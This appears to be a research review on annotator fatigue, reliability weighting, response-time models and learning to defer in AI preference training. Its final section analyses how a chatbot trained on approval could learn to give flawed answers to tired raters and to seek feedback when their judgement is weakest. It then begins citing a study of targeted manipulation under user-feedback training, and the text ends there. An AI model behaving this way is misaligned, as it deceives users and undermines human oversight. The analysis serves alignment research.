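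The labeller should label the item again without seeing her earlier answer or when she gave it. Afterwards, the developer can show her both answers and ask why they differ. Her explanation can provide the evidence that Bernheim and Rangel require before calling a choice a mistake. The other designs can estimate how often mistakes and changed preferences occur, but asking her gives evidence about a particular label. However, people may invent reasons for choices they barely remember.

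### Clicks, scrolling and time spent

Repeat and gold items use up labels, so researchers have looked for signs of poor work in data that a website can record without collecting extra labels. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011) used a script to record clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, keystrokes and pauses while people worked on Mechanical Turk, and a model to predict the quality of the result from these traces. They called the method "task fingerprinting".

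In one task, 21 people returned 185 word lists on which they had ticked the nouns. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with actual accuracy when it used only the traces, and 0.89 when it was also given each worker's identity. The predictions therefore accounted for about 11% of the variation in accuracy without identity and about 80% with it, so most of the predictable variation was between people. Even the 0.33 may partly reflect differences between people, because lists by the same person could appear in both the training and the test data, and the model could have learned individual habits.

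The traces predicted the rated quality of image tags (a correlation of 0.59) better than answers to reading comprehension questions (0.26). In the tagging task, Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked half the workers to cheat cleverly, which should make low effort easier to detect. Fatigue may change the traces less, since a tired but conscientious person could scroll through the whole text and take in less of it. To detect that, a model would have to compare each person's traces with their usual ones.

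Time spent on an item is the simplest evidence, but its meaning depends on the item. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) studied workers who judged whether a web link matched a name in a news article. Overall, very fast and very slow answers were less accurate. But among 13 correct links with more than ten judgements each, slower answers were significantly more accurate for three and significantly less accurate for two. Workers who took longer did better on "Southern Avenue", an ambiguous name, but worse on "Switzerland", which most people could judge at a glance. A rule that gives less weight to fast answers would therefore improve results for "Southern Avenue" and worsen them for "Switzerland".

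Their model, BCCTime, therefore estimates a separate time window for each item. It assumes that every label comes from one of two processes:

- a genuine attempt, which falls inside the item's window and follows the worker's confusion matrix
- an invalid attempt, which can take any length of time and is unrelated to the right answer.

The model estimates how likely each worker is to make a genuine attempt, together with the windows, the confusion matrices and the true labels. A label outside the window has little influence on the answer.

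Venanzi and colleagues also tested a version with the propensities but no time windows, which shows how much the times contributed. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | American workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrices only | 0.642 | 0.541 |
| With propensities | 0.774 | 0.618 |
| With propensities and time windows | 0.780 | 0.693 |

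Time windows thus added almost nothing for the American workers and 0.075 for the Indian workers. On a third dataset, of tweets about the weather, BCCTime's average recall was 0.730, compared with 0.727 for a simple majority vote.

BCCTime gives each worker one propensity for the whole campaign. A natural extension would let it vary with the hour or the time since a break. The extended model would still discount an expert who knows the answer and so responds faster than everyone else.

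### Response times in preference comparisons

Recent work on preference learning uses response times to measure how strongly people prefer one answer. Much of it relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two answers until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold b. The drift v is the difference between the two answers' values to her. She picks the answer she prefers with probability σ(2bv), and her average response time is

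(b/v) · tanh(bv).

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains that this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when the response times are left out. The quantity 2b then serves as the choice precision, β. With a higher threshold, the labeller waits for more evidence, so her choices are slower but more consistent.

The table shows why a fast answer is ambiguous. One unit of time in the model is a minute.

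| | Drift v | Threshold b | Picks the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 1 | 1 | 88% | 46 seconds |
| Strong preference or easy item | 2 | 1 | 98% | 29 seconds |
| Careless labeller | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 14 seconds |
| Weak preference or hard item | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 55 seconds |

Both a strong preference and carelessness make answers faster. Individual times vary so much around these averages that a single 20-second answer could easily come from any of the four rows. Consistency over many similar comparisons distinguishes a strong preference from carelessness, because choices become more consistent when the preference is strong and less consistent when the labeller is careless.

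Slow answers are also ambiguous. A tired labeller may take in less from each paragraph without lowering her standards, which would reduce the drift v and leave the threshold b unchanged. She would then look the same as a rested person with a weaker preference. A developer can detect a lower threshold from response times, but needs rested people to judge the same pair to find out why the drift is low.

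*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a signal of preference strength when training reward models. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use response times to recover the average preference of anonymous labellers who want different things. Choices alone can't identify this average. They prove that the method works even if each person makes only one choice. In simulations and an existing experiment where people chose between earlier and later rewards, it outperformed methods that use only choices.

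Their main proofs assume that everyone has the same threshold, which they describe as equivalent to assuming a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry model. Labellers who become careless when tired would violate this assumption. Suppose a tired labeller has a drift of 1, which represents the strength of her preference, and a threshold of 0.5, but the learner assumes a threshold of 1. If it uses only her choices, it infers a drift of 0.5, half the true value. A simple estimator that also uses times, dividing the average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) by the average time, gives a drift of 2, twice the true value.

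Estimating the shared threshold from the data doesn't solve the problem. Echenique and colleagues' method relies on the fastest answers, which come mostly from people with low thresholds. If a fixed share of labels came from people with a threshold of 0.5 and the rest from people with a threshold of 1, the estimate would approach 0.5 as the data grew. Echenique and colleagues discuss possible adjustments for unequal thresholds. One option would be to estimate a separate threshold for each context, such as each hour since the last break.

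Developers would also have to record response times properly. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference datasets don't yet include them. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that developers can recover response times from ordinary timestamps, but the interval between two submissions also includes breaks and phone calls. In the noun task, which took 73 seconds, Mechanical Turk's own figure differed from the time people spent working by an average of 21 seconds.

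*How Annotation Trains Annotators* discarded such outliers, intervals shorter than one minute or longer than 20, on the grounds that they probably reflected skipped texts or breaks. That is reasonable for measuring how practice affects speed, but it would remove some of the evidence needed to study fatigue, because tired people may skip texts and take more breaks.

Labellers have to read chatbot answers before judging them, so the time they take depends on the answers' length as well as on the preference. Speed may not predict quality at all. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* found no relationship between speed and agreement in the Setswana campaign.

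### Why behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors

Even a complete record of someone's choices doesn't show which ones were mistakes. Imagine that a labeller always picks the thorough answer in the morning and the short one in the evening. Her choices fit all of these explanations perfectly:

- She always wants the thorough answer and makes mistakes in the evening.
- She always wants the short answer and makes mistakes in the morning.
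- She wants a different answer at each time and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she picks and always chooses wrongly.
- She has no preference and follows a habit.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It splits behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing her in more situations doesn't help, because even perfect predictions of her behaviour wouldn't identify her reward function.

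Citing an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Explanations in which the person is perfectly rational, perfectly irrational or indifferent are among the simplest, because they need little more than a description of her behaviour. An explanation that most people would find reasonable must also specify her biases, such as how much worse she judges after six hours. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite preferences.

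They argue only informally that reasonable explanations are more complex, and they state this as a conjecture. The result doesn't rule out learning preferences from behaviour, but it means that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act, which observation can't supply. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out people consistently choosing what they like least.

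Each kind of data in this section becomes useful for separating preferences from errors only with an assumption of this kind:

| Data | Assumption that links it to errors or preferences |
|---|---|
| Gold items | The developer's answer is right, and the labeller was trying to give it |
| Repeats in the same context | She wants the same thing both times, so a changed answer contains an error |
| Several labellers on one item | They share a right answer or a preference, so the outlier is probably wrong |
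| Review when rested | Her rested judgement is the standard |
| Clicks and completion times | Careful work leaves recognisable traces or takes a certain time |
| Response times | Stronger preferences produce faster answers, with the same threshold for everyone |

Random order isn't in the table because it supplies no such assumption. It can show that working in the evening caused the labeller to choose more short answers, but not whether the evening or morning choices were wrong.

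The regress that Bernheim and Rangel describe is one reason to doubt a labeller's own verdict on her choices. Another is that her verdict on her evening choices could depend on how the developer asks for it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when merely the order of the questions changes. In one experiment they describe, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

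A conclusion based on several kinds of data depends less on any one assumption. If gold items, colleagues' labels and the labeller's own rested review all contradict her evening answers on a tumour scan, few people would object to calling those answers errors. A preference comparison usually has no gold answer, and colleagues on the same shift may share her bias. The developer then relies mostly on her rested review, and has to assume that what she wants in the morning is what she really wants.

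## Does using the reliability estimates improve results?

The more reliability varies between contexts, the more a learner can gain by weighting labels. The possible gain is easiest to calculate for a nearly even question, such as a preference comparison in which 52% of people would choose answer A on reflection. Write that share as ½ + ε, and suppose a labeller's choice matches her considered judgement with probability q. She then chooses A with probability

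q(½ + ε) + (1 − q)(½ − ε) = ½ + (2q − 1)ε.

If a labeller is correct with probability q, her errors multiply the lead the learner is trying to detect by 2q − 1 but barely change the random scatter of the choices. The information in a label is therefore proportional to (2q − 1)². *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines reliability as 2q − 1, so a perfect labeller scores 1 and one who guesses scores 0. A label with q = 0.90 carries 64% as much information as a perfect one, compared with 36% at q = 0.80 and 4% at q = 0.60.

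If half the labels come from each of two contexts, ideal weights give the average of the two squares as the information per label. Equal weights give the square of the average, which is lower.

| Reliability in the two contexts | Ideal weights | Equal weights | Gain from ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2% |
| 0.90 and 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 7% |
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 36% |

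A gain of 36% means that a developer who weights all labels equally would need 36% more labels to learn as much. The middle row shows the example labeller who tired over six hours. Her decline is about as large as the biggest difference in average accuracy among the studies of label quality, excluding the Setswana disagreements. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is 1.5 times as large as hers on the log-odds scale, and only a few individuals in those studies clearly declined that much. For a typical workforce, ideal weights would therefore probably help about as much as collecting a few percent more labels.

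Deleting every label from the worse context would achieve most of the 36% gain in the last row, but in the first row it would lose about a third of the information that equal weights give.

Weighting can help more when items have a right answer and many labels each. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) calculates how fast a majority vote's error rate falls as labellers are added, and proves that this matches the best possible rate only if all labellers are equally reliable. By the same kind of calculation, a simple majority would eventually need about 6% more labels to match an ideally weighted vote if the reliabilities were 0.90 and 0.80, and 58% more if they were 0.90 and 0.60. In an example from *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) with six bad workers in a group, ideal weights cut the error rate from about 2% to 1%. The paper finds little benefit when most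 workers are equally good.

### What errors in the weights cost

These gains assume that the learner knows the reliabilities. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that when the reliabilities are fixed but unknown, no rule for voting with estimates of them is optimal in every case.

Suppose the learner knows that fresh labels have a reliability of 0.90 but has to estimate the reliability of tired ones, whose true value is 0.80. For nearly even questions, the ideal weight of a label is proportional to 2q − 1, where q is its reliability. If the learner's estimate for tired labels is below about 0.72 or above 0.90, its weights do worse than equal ones. With only 20 gold items from tired labellers, the estimate would fall outside this range about a quarter of the time, and the 2% gain over equal weights would disappear on average. With 200 gold items, the learner would keep about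 nine tenths of that gain.

If the true reliability of tired labels is 0.60, the learner can still benefit from estimates with larger errors. With 20 gold items, the average gain is still 28%, down from 36%. Estimates are therefore most useful when the effect is large, which is also when a developer needs the least data to detect it.

### Deciding when to rely on a tiring expert

The closest experiments use reliability estimates to decide who should answer. In learning to defer, a classifier either labels an item itself or passes it to a human expert. The best rule is to pass the item on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier is 85% sure of its answer, it should pass the item to an expert who is right 90% of the time, but label it itself if fatigue has lowered her accuracy to 73%.

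Mou and colleagues built a system that learns this rule for an expert whose accuracy changes. It gives one score to each possible label and another to deferring, and chooses the option with the highest score. During training, a correct answer from the expert raises the score for deferring. With enough data, the score for deferring becomes proportional to the expert's current chance of being right, and each label's score becomes proportional to the classifier's probability for that label. Choosing the highest score then gives the best rule.

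A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one item to the next, supplies the information about the expert. At each step it receives the current item and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. In use, the system can check the expert only on items it has passed to her, so between those items it reuses the last result.

Tracking the expert's accuracy improves results only if it is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the classifier's confidence. Otherwise, the best decision never changes.

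#### Three drifting annotators

Mou and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, the image collection used for the CIFAR-10H records. They simulated experts by smoothing the accuracy curves of three real workers. The table compares their recurrent system with a standard one that assumes constant accuracy.

| Worker's pattern | Standard system | Recurrent system | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
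| Sharp late decline | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.3 |
| Brief collapse and recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 2.2 |
| Improvement, then a partial decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.9 |

A simpler version, which learned a separate deferral rule for each of the 50 positions in a sequence, did about equally well. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered the recurrent system's performance by at most 0.36 points. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing when in the session this expert would do badly, which was possible because the test expert followed the same curve as the training expert.

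Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' actual answers in their original order. The gains were 3.8 points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 points (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9). This is useful evidence that the result holds when some images are harder for people than others, a difference the simulation did not include. But each training curve came from the same 200 answers that the test replayed, so the system already had a good description of when each worker would fail. The replay therefore doesn't show that a system could have predicted the late decline from an earlier session.

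Their tests with unexpected changes come closer to that situation. When the simulated experts' accuracy dropped by 15 points for five steps, a change training hadn't included, the recurrent system's advantage during the drop shrank to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.15 points. Feedback became more useful, contributing between 0.2 and 0.6 points. After the 50 steps it had trained on, the recurrent system fell 1.6 points behind the standard one for the third worker when the simulated accuracy stayed 10 points below its level at step 50.

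The three workers aren't representative either. Fewer than 1% of workers had a sharp fall in accuracy, and Mou and colleagues chose these three from that group because their drift was pronounced. The gains therefore show how much tracking can help when workers are unusually variable.

#### The chest X-ray test

In a second experiment, a simulated radiologist helped identify 14 findings on chest X-rays. Modelling the radiologist's changing accuracy raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.792 to about 0.836. In a version based on emergency-department schedules, it rose from 0.774 to about 0.806.

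Mou and colleagues took the weekly pattern from a study that measured how closely 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists matched the final reports. The similarity usually declined during the day and partly recovered around midday. They rescaled the pattern to between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of accuracy that individual radiologists had shown on different findings. They found that the drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decisions.

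They therefore multiplied the fluctuations within each day by six for the main group, so that the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. It shows that the system can follow large swings in accuracy, though the system did not benefit from tracking the smaller, more realistic ones.

### An expert who tires with every item

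Asking an expert about one item may make her less accurate on the next. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, include this effect by making accuracy depend on workload ρ, the number of items the system has already sent her. During a warm-up of ρ_peak items, her accuracy is

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ/ρ_peak)²,

and after that it is

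w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base)/(1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid))).

Accuracy rises from w₀ to w_peak, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards w_base. The decline is half complete at ρ_mid items, and k controls how steeply accuracy falls. With one set of values from the paper and a session of 200 items, an expert starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after 10 items. Her accuracy is still 98% after 50 items, but drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

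The system should therefore save her for items where she adds most. Suppose it sends her 75 easy images that she classifies only slightly better than the classifier does. By the time a hard one arrives and the classifier is close to guessing, she is 15 points below her peak. A rule that considers one item at a time can't account for this decline. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to plan over the whole session, with a reward for each right answer and limits on the share of items that go to the expert.

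They compared their system, FALCON, with four methods that assume constant accuracy. The scores below, from a dataset of everyday images in 100 categories, summarise accuracy over every possible division of work between the classifier and the expert. A score of 100 would be perfect.

| Simulated fatigue | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best other method | FALCON, trained on a broad range of patterns | Best other method |
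|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When the fatigue pattern in training matched the one in testing, FALCON's advantage grew from 0.8 points with little fatigue to 5.0 with rapid fatigue. In the main tests, which used randomly drawn fatigue patterns, FALCON led the best alternative by 3.0 points on these images and by 0.9 to 1.5 on three other datasets.

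Some of these tests simulated severe fatigue, with accuracy falling from above 90% to below 50% within 80 items in the rapid case. Zhang and colleagues also tried a curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did better than the alternatives, but the expert was still simulated, and the images showed colon tissue rather than breast tissue. The decline was also much steeper than in the English screening records, where estimated cancer detection fell by about one point over 200 cases.

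Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test real people and that hard items may be more tiring than easy ones. In their model, the expert also never recovers during a session, even if the classifier handles the next 50 items while she waits. A system that relied on this assumption would give her too little work after a break.

### Choosing among tired annotators

The master's dissertation *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) combines estimates of fatigue and mood to choose who labels each item. A model picks the items with its least certain predictions. For each item, a selector ranks 30 simulated annotators by predicted accuracy, using their past accuracy, their mood on a scale from 1 to 10 and how many labels they have recently given.

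In the simulation, each point of mood above or below an annotator's usual level changes the annotator's accuracy by 6%. Fatigue sets in after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and increases with every further 20 labels. Mortágua found no measurements of how much each step of fatigue should lower accuracy, so she tried reductions of 2% and 4%. She ran the test on five datasets and three groups of annotators, with up to 1,224 labels in each run.

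| Compared with using past accuracy alone | 2% reduction per step | 4% reduction per step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | +37% | +42% |
| Accuracy of the trained model | +2.5% | +3.7% |

The model improved much less than its labels did. On the breast cancer data, where the model started above 95% accuracy, the better labels made almost no difference.

Unlike a real selector, this one was given everyone's exact mood and predicted fatigue with the same rule that the simulation used to produce errors. Workload also skews the comparison, because a system that selects only on past accuracy can keep choosing the same few people and exhaust them. If it had shared the work equally, each of the 30 annotators would have given about 14 labels in two periods, well below the 50 at which fatigue began. Simple rotation would therefore have removed the simulated fatigue without estimating anyone's state,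 although it would also have used less accurate people. Mortágua didn't test rotation, so we can't tell how much the fatigue estimates add to a sensible division of work.

### Weighting, sending the item elsewhere or asking again

A learner that estimates a label's reliability at 0.73 can reduce the label's weight, give the item to someone else or ask for another label later. To see how the results differ, suppose each item has two equally likely answers, one of which is right. A classifier is right 85% of the time, a tired labeller 73% and a rested one 90%, and their errors are independent.

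| What the system does | Human labels per item | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Weights the classifier and the tired labeller equally, and picks at random if they disagree | 1 | 79% |
| Weights them by reliability | 1 | 85% |
| Keeps the item for the classifier | 0 | 85% |
| Sends it to a rested labeller instead | 1 | 90% |
| Asks a rested labeller later if the tired one disagrees with the classifier | 1.34 | 93% |

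Weighting prevents the tired labeller from making the answers worse, but her label never changes the classifier's answer. Her label can still be used to estimate how certain that answer is. When she agrees with the classifier, the answer is right 94% of the time, and when she disagrees, the classifier is right only 68% of the time. A model that trains on soft labels can use this difference.

Routing an item to a rested person gives a better answer for the same number of labels. But someone rested must be available, and the system must detect fatigue before it assigns the item, whereas a learner that weights labels can wait for evidence from the whole shift. Routing can also overload the best people, as in Mortágua's simulation, unless the system accounts for how the extra work reduces their later accuracy.

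Asking a rested labeller for a second label gives the best result here, and the system needs to do this for only 34% of items. On the rest, the tired labeller and the classifier agree, and a rested labeller's vote can't outweigh both, so asking again wouldn't change any answers. The drawbacks are the extra labels and the delay until someone is rested. The result also depends on the classifier's errors being independent of the tired labeller's. If the classifier learned from tired people's labels, it may repeat their mistakes, and the system won't ask for a second label on the items where both make the same mistake.

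For preferences, the choice also affects whose judgement counts. Leaving a comparison to a model replaces the labeller's preference with the model's guess, and sending it to a colleague replaces it with the colleague's preference. Asking the same labeller again when she is rested keeps her view in the data. It can also reveal the kind of change that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a "rater state shift", whereas a lower weight would only reduce the effect of that change.

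### The missing test in reward-model training

No published experiment seems to have trained a reward model with weights based on the time of day, hours worked or time since a break, so the claim that such weights improve a chatbot is untested. Per-labeller weights have improved preference optimisation in some tests, but those tests don't show whether adjusting for these conditions would help further.

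Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, come closest to the general idea. They learn a weight for each comparison, chosen to improve the finished reward model's performance on a small, trusted dataset. They start with equal weights and train the reward model for a while. They then calculate how a slight change in each weight would have affected the loss on the trusted data, adjust the weights and repeat.

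For large datasets, they replace the separate weights with a rule,

w = ln(1 + exp(ψ·φ + ψ₀)),

where φ is a list of numbers describing the comparison, and the procedure learns ψ and ψ₀. The formula keeps every weight positive and can give weights to comparisons that arrive later.

Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. The trusted data contained 6,796 comparisons about science, mathematics and coding. On separate questions of the same kind, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than equal weights. The best method that selected useful examples instead of weighting them had a loss of 0.619.

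Part of this gain probably came from giving more weight to technical questions, since the test was technical and the training data were general. The weights depended on the examples, and the rule's inputs did not include when someone made a comparison. A developer could add hours worked and time of day to φ and use comparisons by rested people as the trusted data. Response times would be a poor substitute for these records. In the data that *ResponseRank* analysed, the typical correlation between response time and preference strength for a single labeller was only −0.08.

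#### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would assign comparisons at random to different points in people's shifts, and each person would work both day and night shifts. Several rested people would independently judge the test comparisons, so that a reward model couldn't score well by reproducing tired people's preferences.

The researchers would then train reward models on the same shift data in several ways:

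- with equal weights
- with one choice precision β per labeller
- with a β that also depends on context
- with the same context-dependent βs, shuffled among each labeller's comparisons.

The shuffled version is the most important control. It has the same mix of high and low precision values (βs), but they no longer match the circumstances in which the rater made the comparisons. If it performs as well as the model with correctly matched βs, the benefit doesn't come from knowing the context. Training another reward model on an equal number of comparisons from rested people would show how much results could improve with better scheduling.

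The test set would have to be large, because the likely effect is small. Suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of test comparisons, and one is one percentage point more accurate overall. The researchers would need about 7,850 comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. They should also repeat the training several times, since reward models trained on the same data can differ by chance.

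Finally, they would train a chatbot with each reward model and ask rested people to compare the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. A small improvement in the reward model may disappear or grow during policy training. The researchers should report results separately for qualities such as length and warmth, where tired people's preferences might shift. If the context-dependent βs improve overall accuracy but the chatbot still gives the short or validating answers that tired labellers favour, the learner has corrected for random errors but not the state bias.

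## What can go wrong when a system infers its labellers' state?

Most experiments on reliability estimates check labellers against known answers. Deployed systems rarely have enough of these, so developers often score people by how much they agree with the majority, or with the model they are helping to train. *Minority Reports* (2025) measures workers against the majority vote because that is the label an annotation platform has. It uses the ambiguity of the image, differences between workers and the worker's recent activity to predict how likely a worker is to disagree with the majority, which makes it close to a fatigue model. It also counts "can't solve" as disagreement, so workers who say they can't tell score no better than workers who give the opposite answer.

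### How a model can confirm its own mistakes

Scoring by agreement fails when a labeller is right and the model is wrong. Suppose a classifier sorts comments into abusive and harmless. It gets every ordinary comment right but misclassifies every sarcastic one, and a fifth of the comments are sarcastic. Each comment gets three votes, from the classifier, a rested labeller and a tired labeller. The rested labeller is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The tired one is right on 90% of ordinary comments but only 30% of sarcastic ones, because she skims them and takes them literally. Within each kind of comment, the two labellers make their errors independently.

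| Voter | Actually right | Agrees with the majority | Weight based on agreement | Weight based on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested labeller | 95% | 83% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Tired labeller | 78% | 92% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Classifier | 80% | 94% | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The rested labeller is the most accurate of the three voters but gets the lowest score. On sarcastic comments the tired labeller usually sides with the classifier, so the rested labeller loses credit for disagreeing with them even when she is right. If the weights reflected true accuracy, she could outvote the other two, and 95% of the final labels would be right. With weights based on agreement, any two voters can outvote the third, so the result is the same as a simple majority, which is right on 85% of all comments but only 29% of sarcastic ones.

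The developer then retrains the classifier on these labels. Since 71% of the labels for sarcastic comments are wrong, the new classifier also misclassifies sarcasm, and the next round of scoring gives the same weights. If the developer replaces the lowest scorer with another person who skims, only 9% of sarcastic comments get the right label. A reliability function fitted to these scores would also slope the wrong way, because labellers would seem to become more accurate as they tired.

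*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a working system with this weakness. The system sorts product names from shop receipts for price statistics. Each person's vote starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 for every agreement with the consensus and falls by 0.1 for every disagreement, within limits of 0 and 2. Once the classifier passes a quality check, it votes under the same rule. Beskorovainyi warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors, and treats the risk as unresolved.

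Beskorovainyi's simulation left the classifier out, but it shows that agreement with a small panel says little about a labeller's accuracy. Two of the 12 simulated labellers were right no more than half the time. With three votes per item, they still ended with a median weight of 1.9, close to the maximum. Beskorovainyi thinks this is probably because each vote makes up a third of the consensus used to judge it, and that consensus is wrong on a fifth of the items. With seven votes per item, their median weight fell to 0.4. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. But it assumes independent errors, and in the sarcasm example the tired labeller and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

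Leaving the classifier out of people's scores helps somewhat. *ActiveLab* (2023) scores each labeller by agreement with other labellers, and uses agreement with the consensus to score only the classifier. In the sarcasm example, the rested and tired labellers would get equal scores, since each agrees with the other equally often. That is better than ranking them in the wrong order, but the learner still has no way to determine which of them is right.

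Mou and colleagues point out that a system that decides whom to ask can also fail to detect an expert's recovery if it rarely passes her items. Suppose it estimates her accuracy at 73% before lunch, while the classifier's confidence in its answers is 85%. She comes back from lunch at 90%, but the system sends her nothing and so gets no evidence that she has improved. Mou and colleagues suggest passing her an occasional item to check whether she has recovered. If she hasn't, sending her one item in 20 lowers accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points.

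### When honest disagreement looks like unreliability

A system can also give a labeller less weight because her preferences differ from those of most of her colleagues. Suppose a company in California collects preference comparisons, a fifth of them from labellers in Nairobi. In four fifths of the comparisons, labellers in both places prefer the same answer. In the rest, they prefer different answers, perhaps because their ideas of politeness differ. Every labeller picks their preferred answer 90% of the time, so all are equally reliable by the definition used for preferences.

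The company scores labellers by how often they agree with the majority, which follows the Californians whenever the two groups differ. The Californians agree with the majority 90% of the time. The Nairobi labellers agree with it on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of comparisons. Their vote weight is therefore 1.0, compared with 2.2 for the Californians, and their share of the total weight falls from 20% to 11%.

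The learner could easily mistake this difference for fatigue. In summer, nine to five in Nairobi is 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. in California. If the database stores California time, the learner would find that reliability drops from 2.2 to 1.0 at "night", as large a drop as the example labeller showed after six hours of work. Storing local time would correct the hour, but the Nairobi labellers would still score 74%. To separate the effects of time and place, the developer has to compare labels the same person gave at different hours.

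A system that treats slow responses as a sign of inattention would also trust second-language speakers less, because they may need longer to read an answer. They may also miss an idiom or a joke. If the system gives each person only one reliability score, those mistakes would lower their weight even on arithmetic questions, where their English hardly matters. These are predictions from how the scores work, and how often they come true for second-language speakers or for people in regions that work at night is an open question.

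There is better evidence that disagreement in general contains useful information. In a study reviewed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sap and colleagues found that people's beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align best with people who are Western, white, college-educated and younger. Davani and colleagues found that on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual labellers' perspectives can outperform models trained on majority votes. A method called jury learning keeps dissenting views available instead of merging them into one label.

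*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes majority voting as a strong baseline but repeats an earlier warning that it may drown out valid minority voices. Reliability weights can make this worse. A simple majority overrules a dissenter on one item, but a learner that also treats her dissent as a mistake reduces her influence on every later item, including ones where her knowledge would have helped.

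Some dissenting labels are mistakes, though. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) tested DisCo, a model that predicts how each labeller would answer. DisCo learned from minority votes that a model with a single "correct" label per item has to discard, but it was less confident about those votes than about majority ones. The paper suggests that some minority votes may be errors on items with an objective answer, and that the model may have trouble learning several answers to the same text. A system that gave all dissent equal weight would therefore learn from some mistaken labels. Showing labellers the same item again can help to tell errors from settled minority views.

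### The incentive to ask when judgement is weak

A learner that can predict when people judge badly could use this to ask for feedback when they are alert, which is the best strategy if training rewards it for gaining accurate information. If training instead rewards it for approval, it does best by asking when people are likely to miss a flaw.

Suppose a chatbot can give an accurate but unwelcome answer or a pleasant but flawed one. People approve of the accurate answer 60% of the time, whether rested or tired. Rested people approve of the flawed answer 20% of the time, and tired people 70% of the time. Half of all ratings come from tired people.

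| What the chatbot can use | Behaviour that gets the most approval | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rater | Gives everyone the accurate answer | 60% |
| The rater's state | Gives rested people the accurate answer and tired people the flawed one | 65% |
| The rater's state and control over when to ask | Asks only tired people and gives them the flawed answer | 70% |

Without information about the rater, the flawed answer would get only 45% approval on average, so training favours the accurate one. Adding information about the rater's state makes training favour the flawed answer for tired people. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training makes any behaviour that earns more approval more likely.

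Giving tired people's ratings less weight doesn't remove the chatbot's incentive to give them flawed answers unless the weight is zero. At a weight of 0.25, the flawed answer earns 0.25 × 70% when the rater is tired and the accurate answer earns 0.25 × 60%, so the flawed answer still earns more reward. A low weight does make any KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, which keeps the chatbot closer to its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot can't tell who is tired, a weight of 0.25 also helps by lowering the flawed answer's average approval from 45% to 30%.

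#### Evidence from training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of targeting in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The settings included conversations about personal problems, help with bookings and advice on risky decisions.

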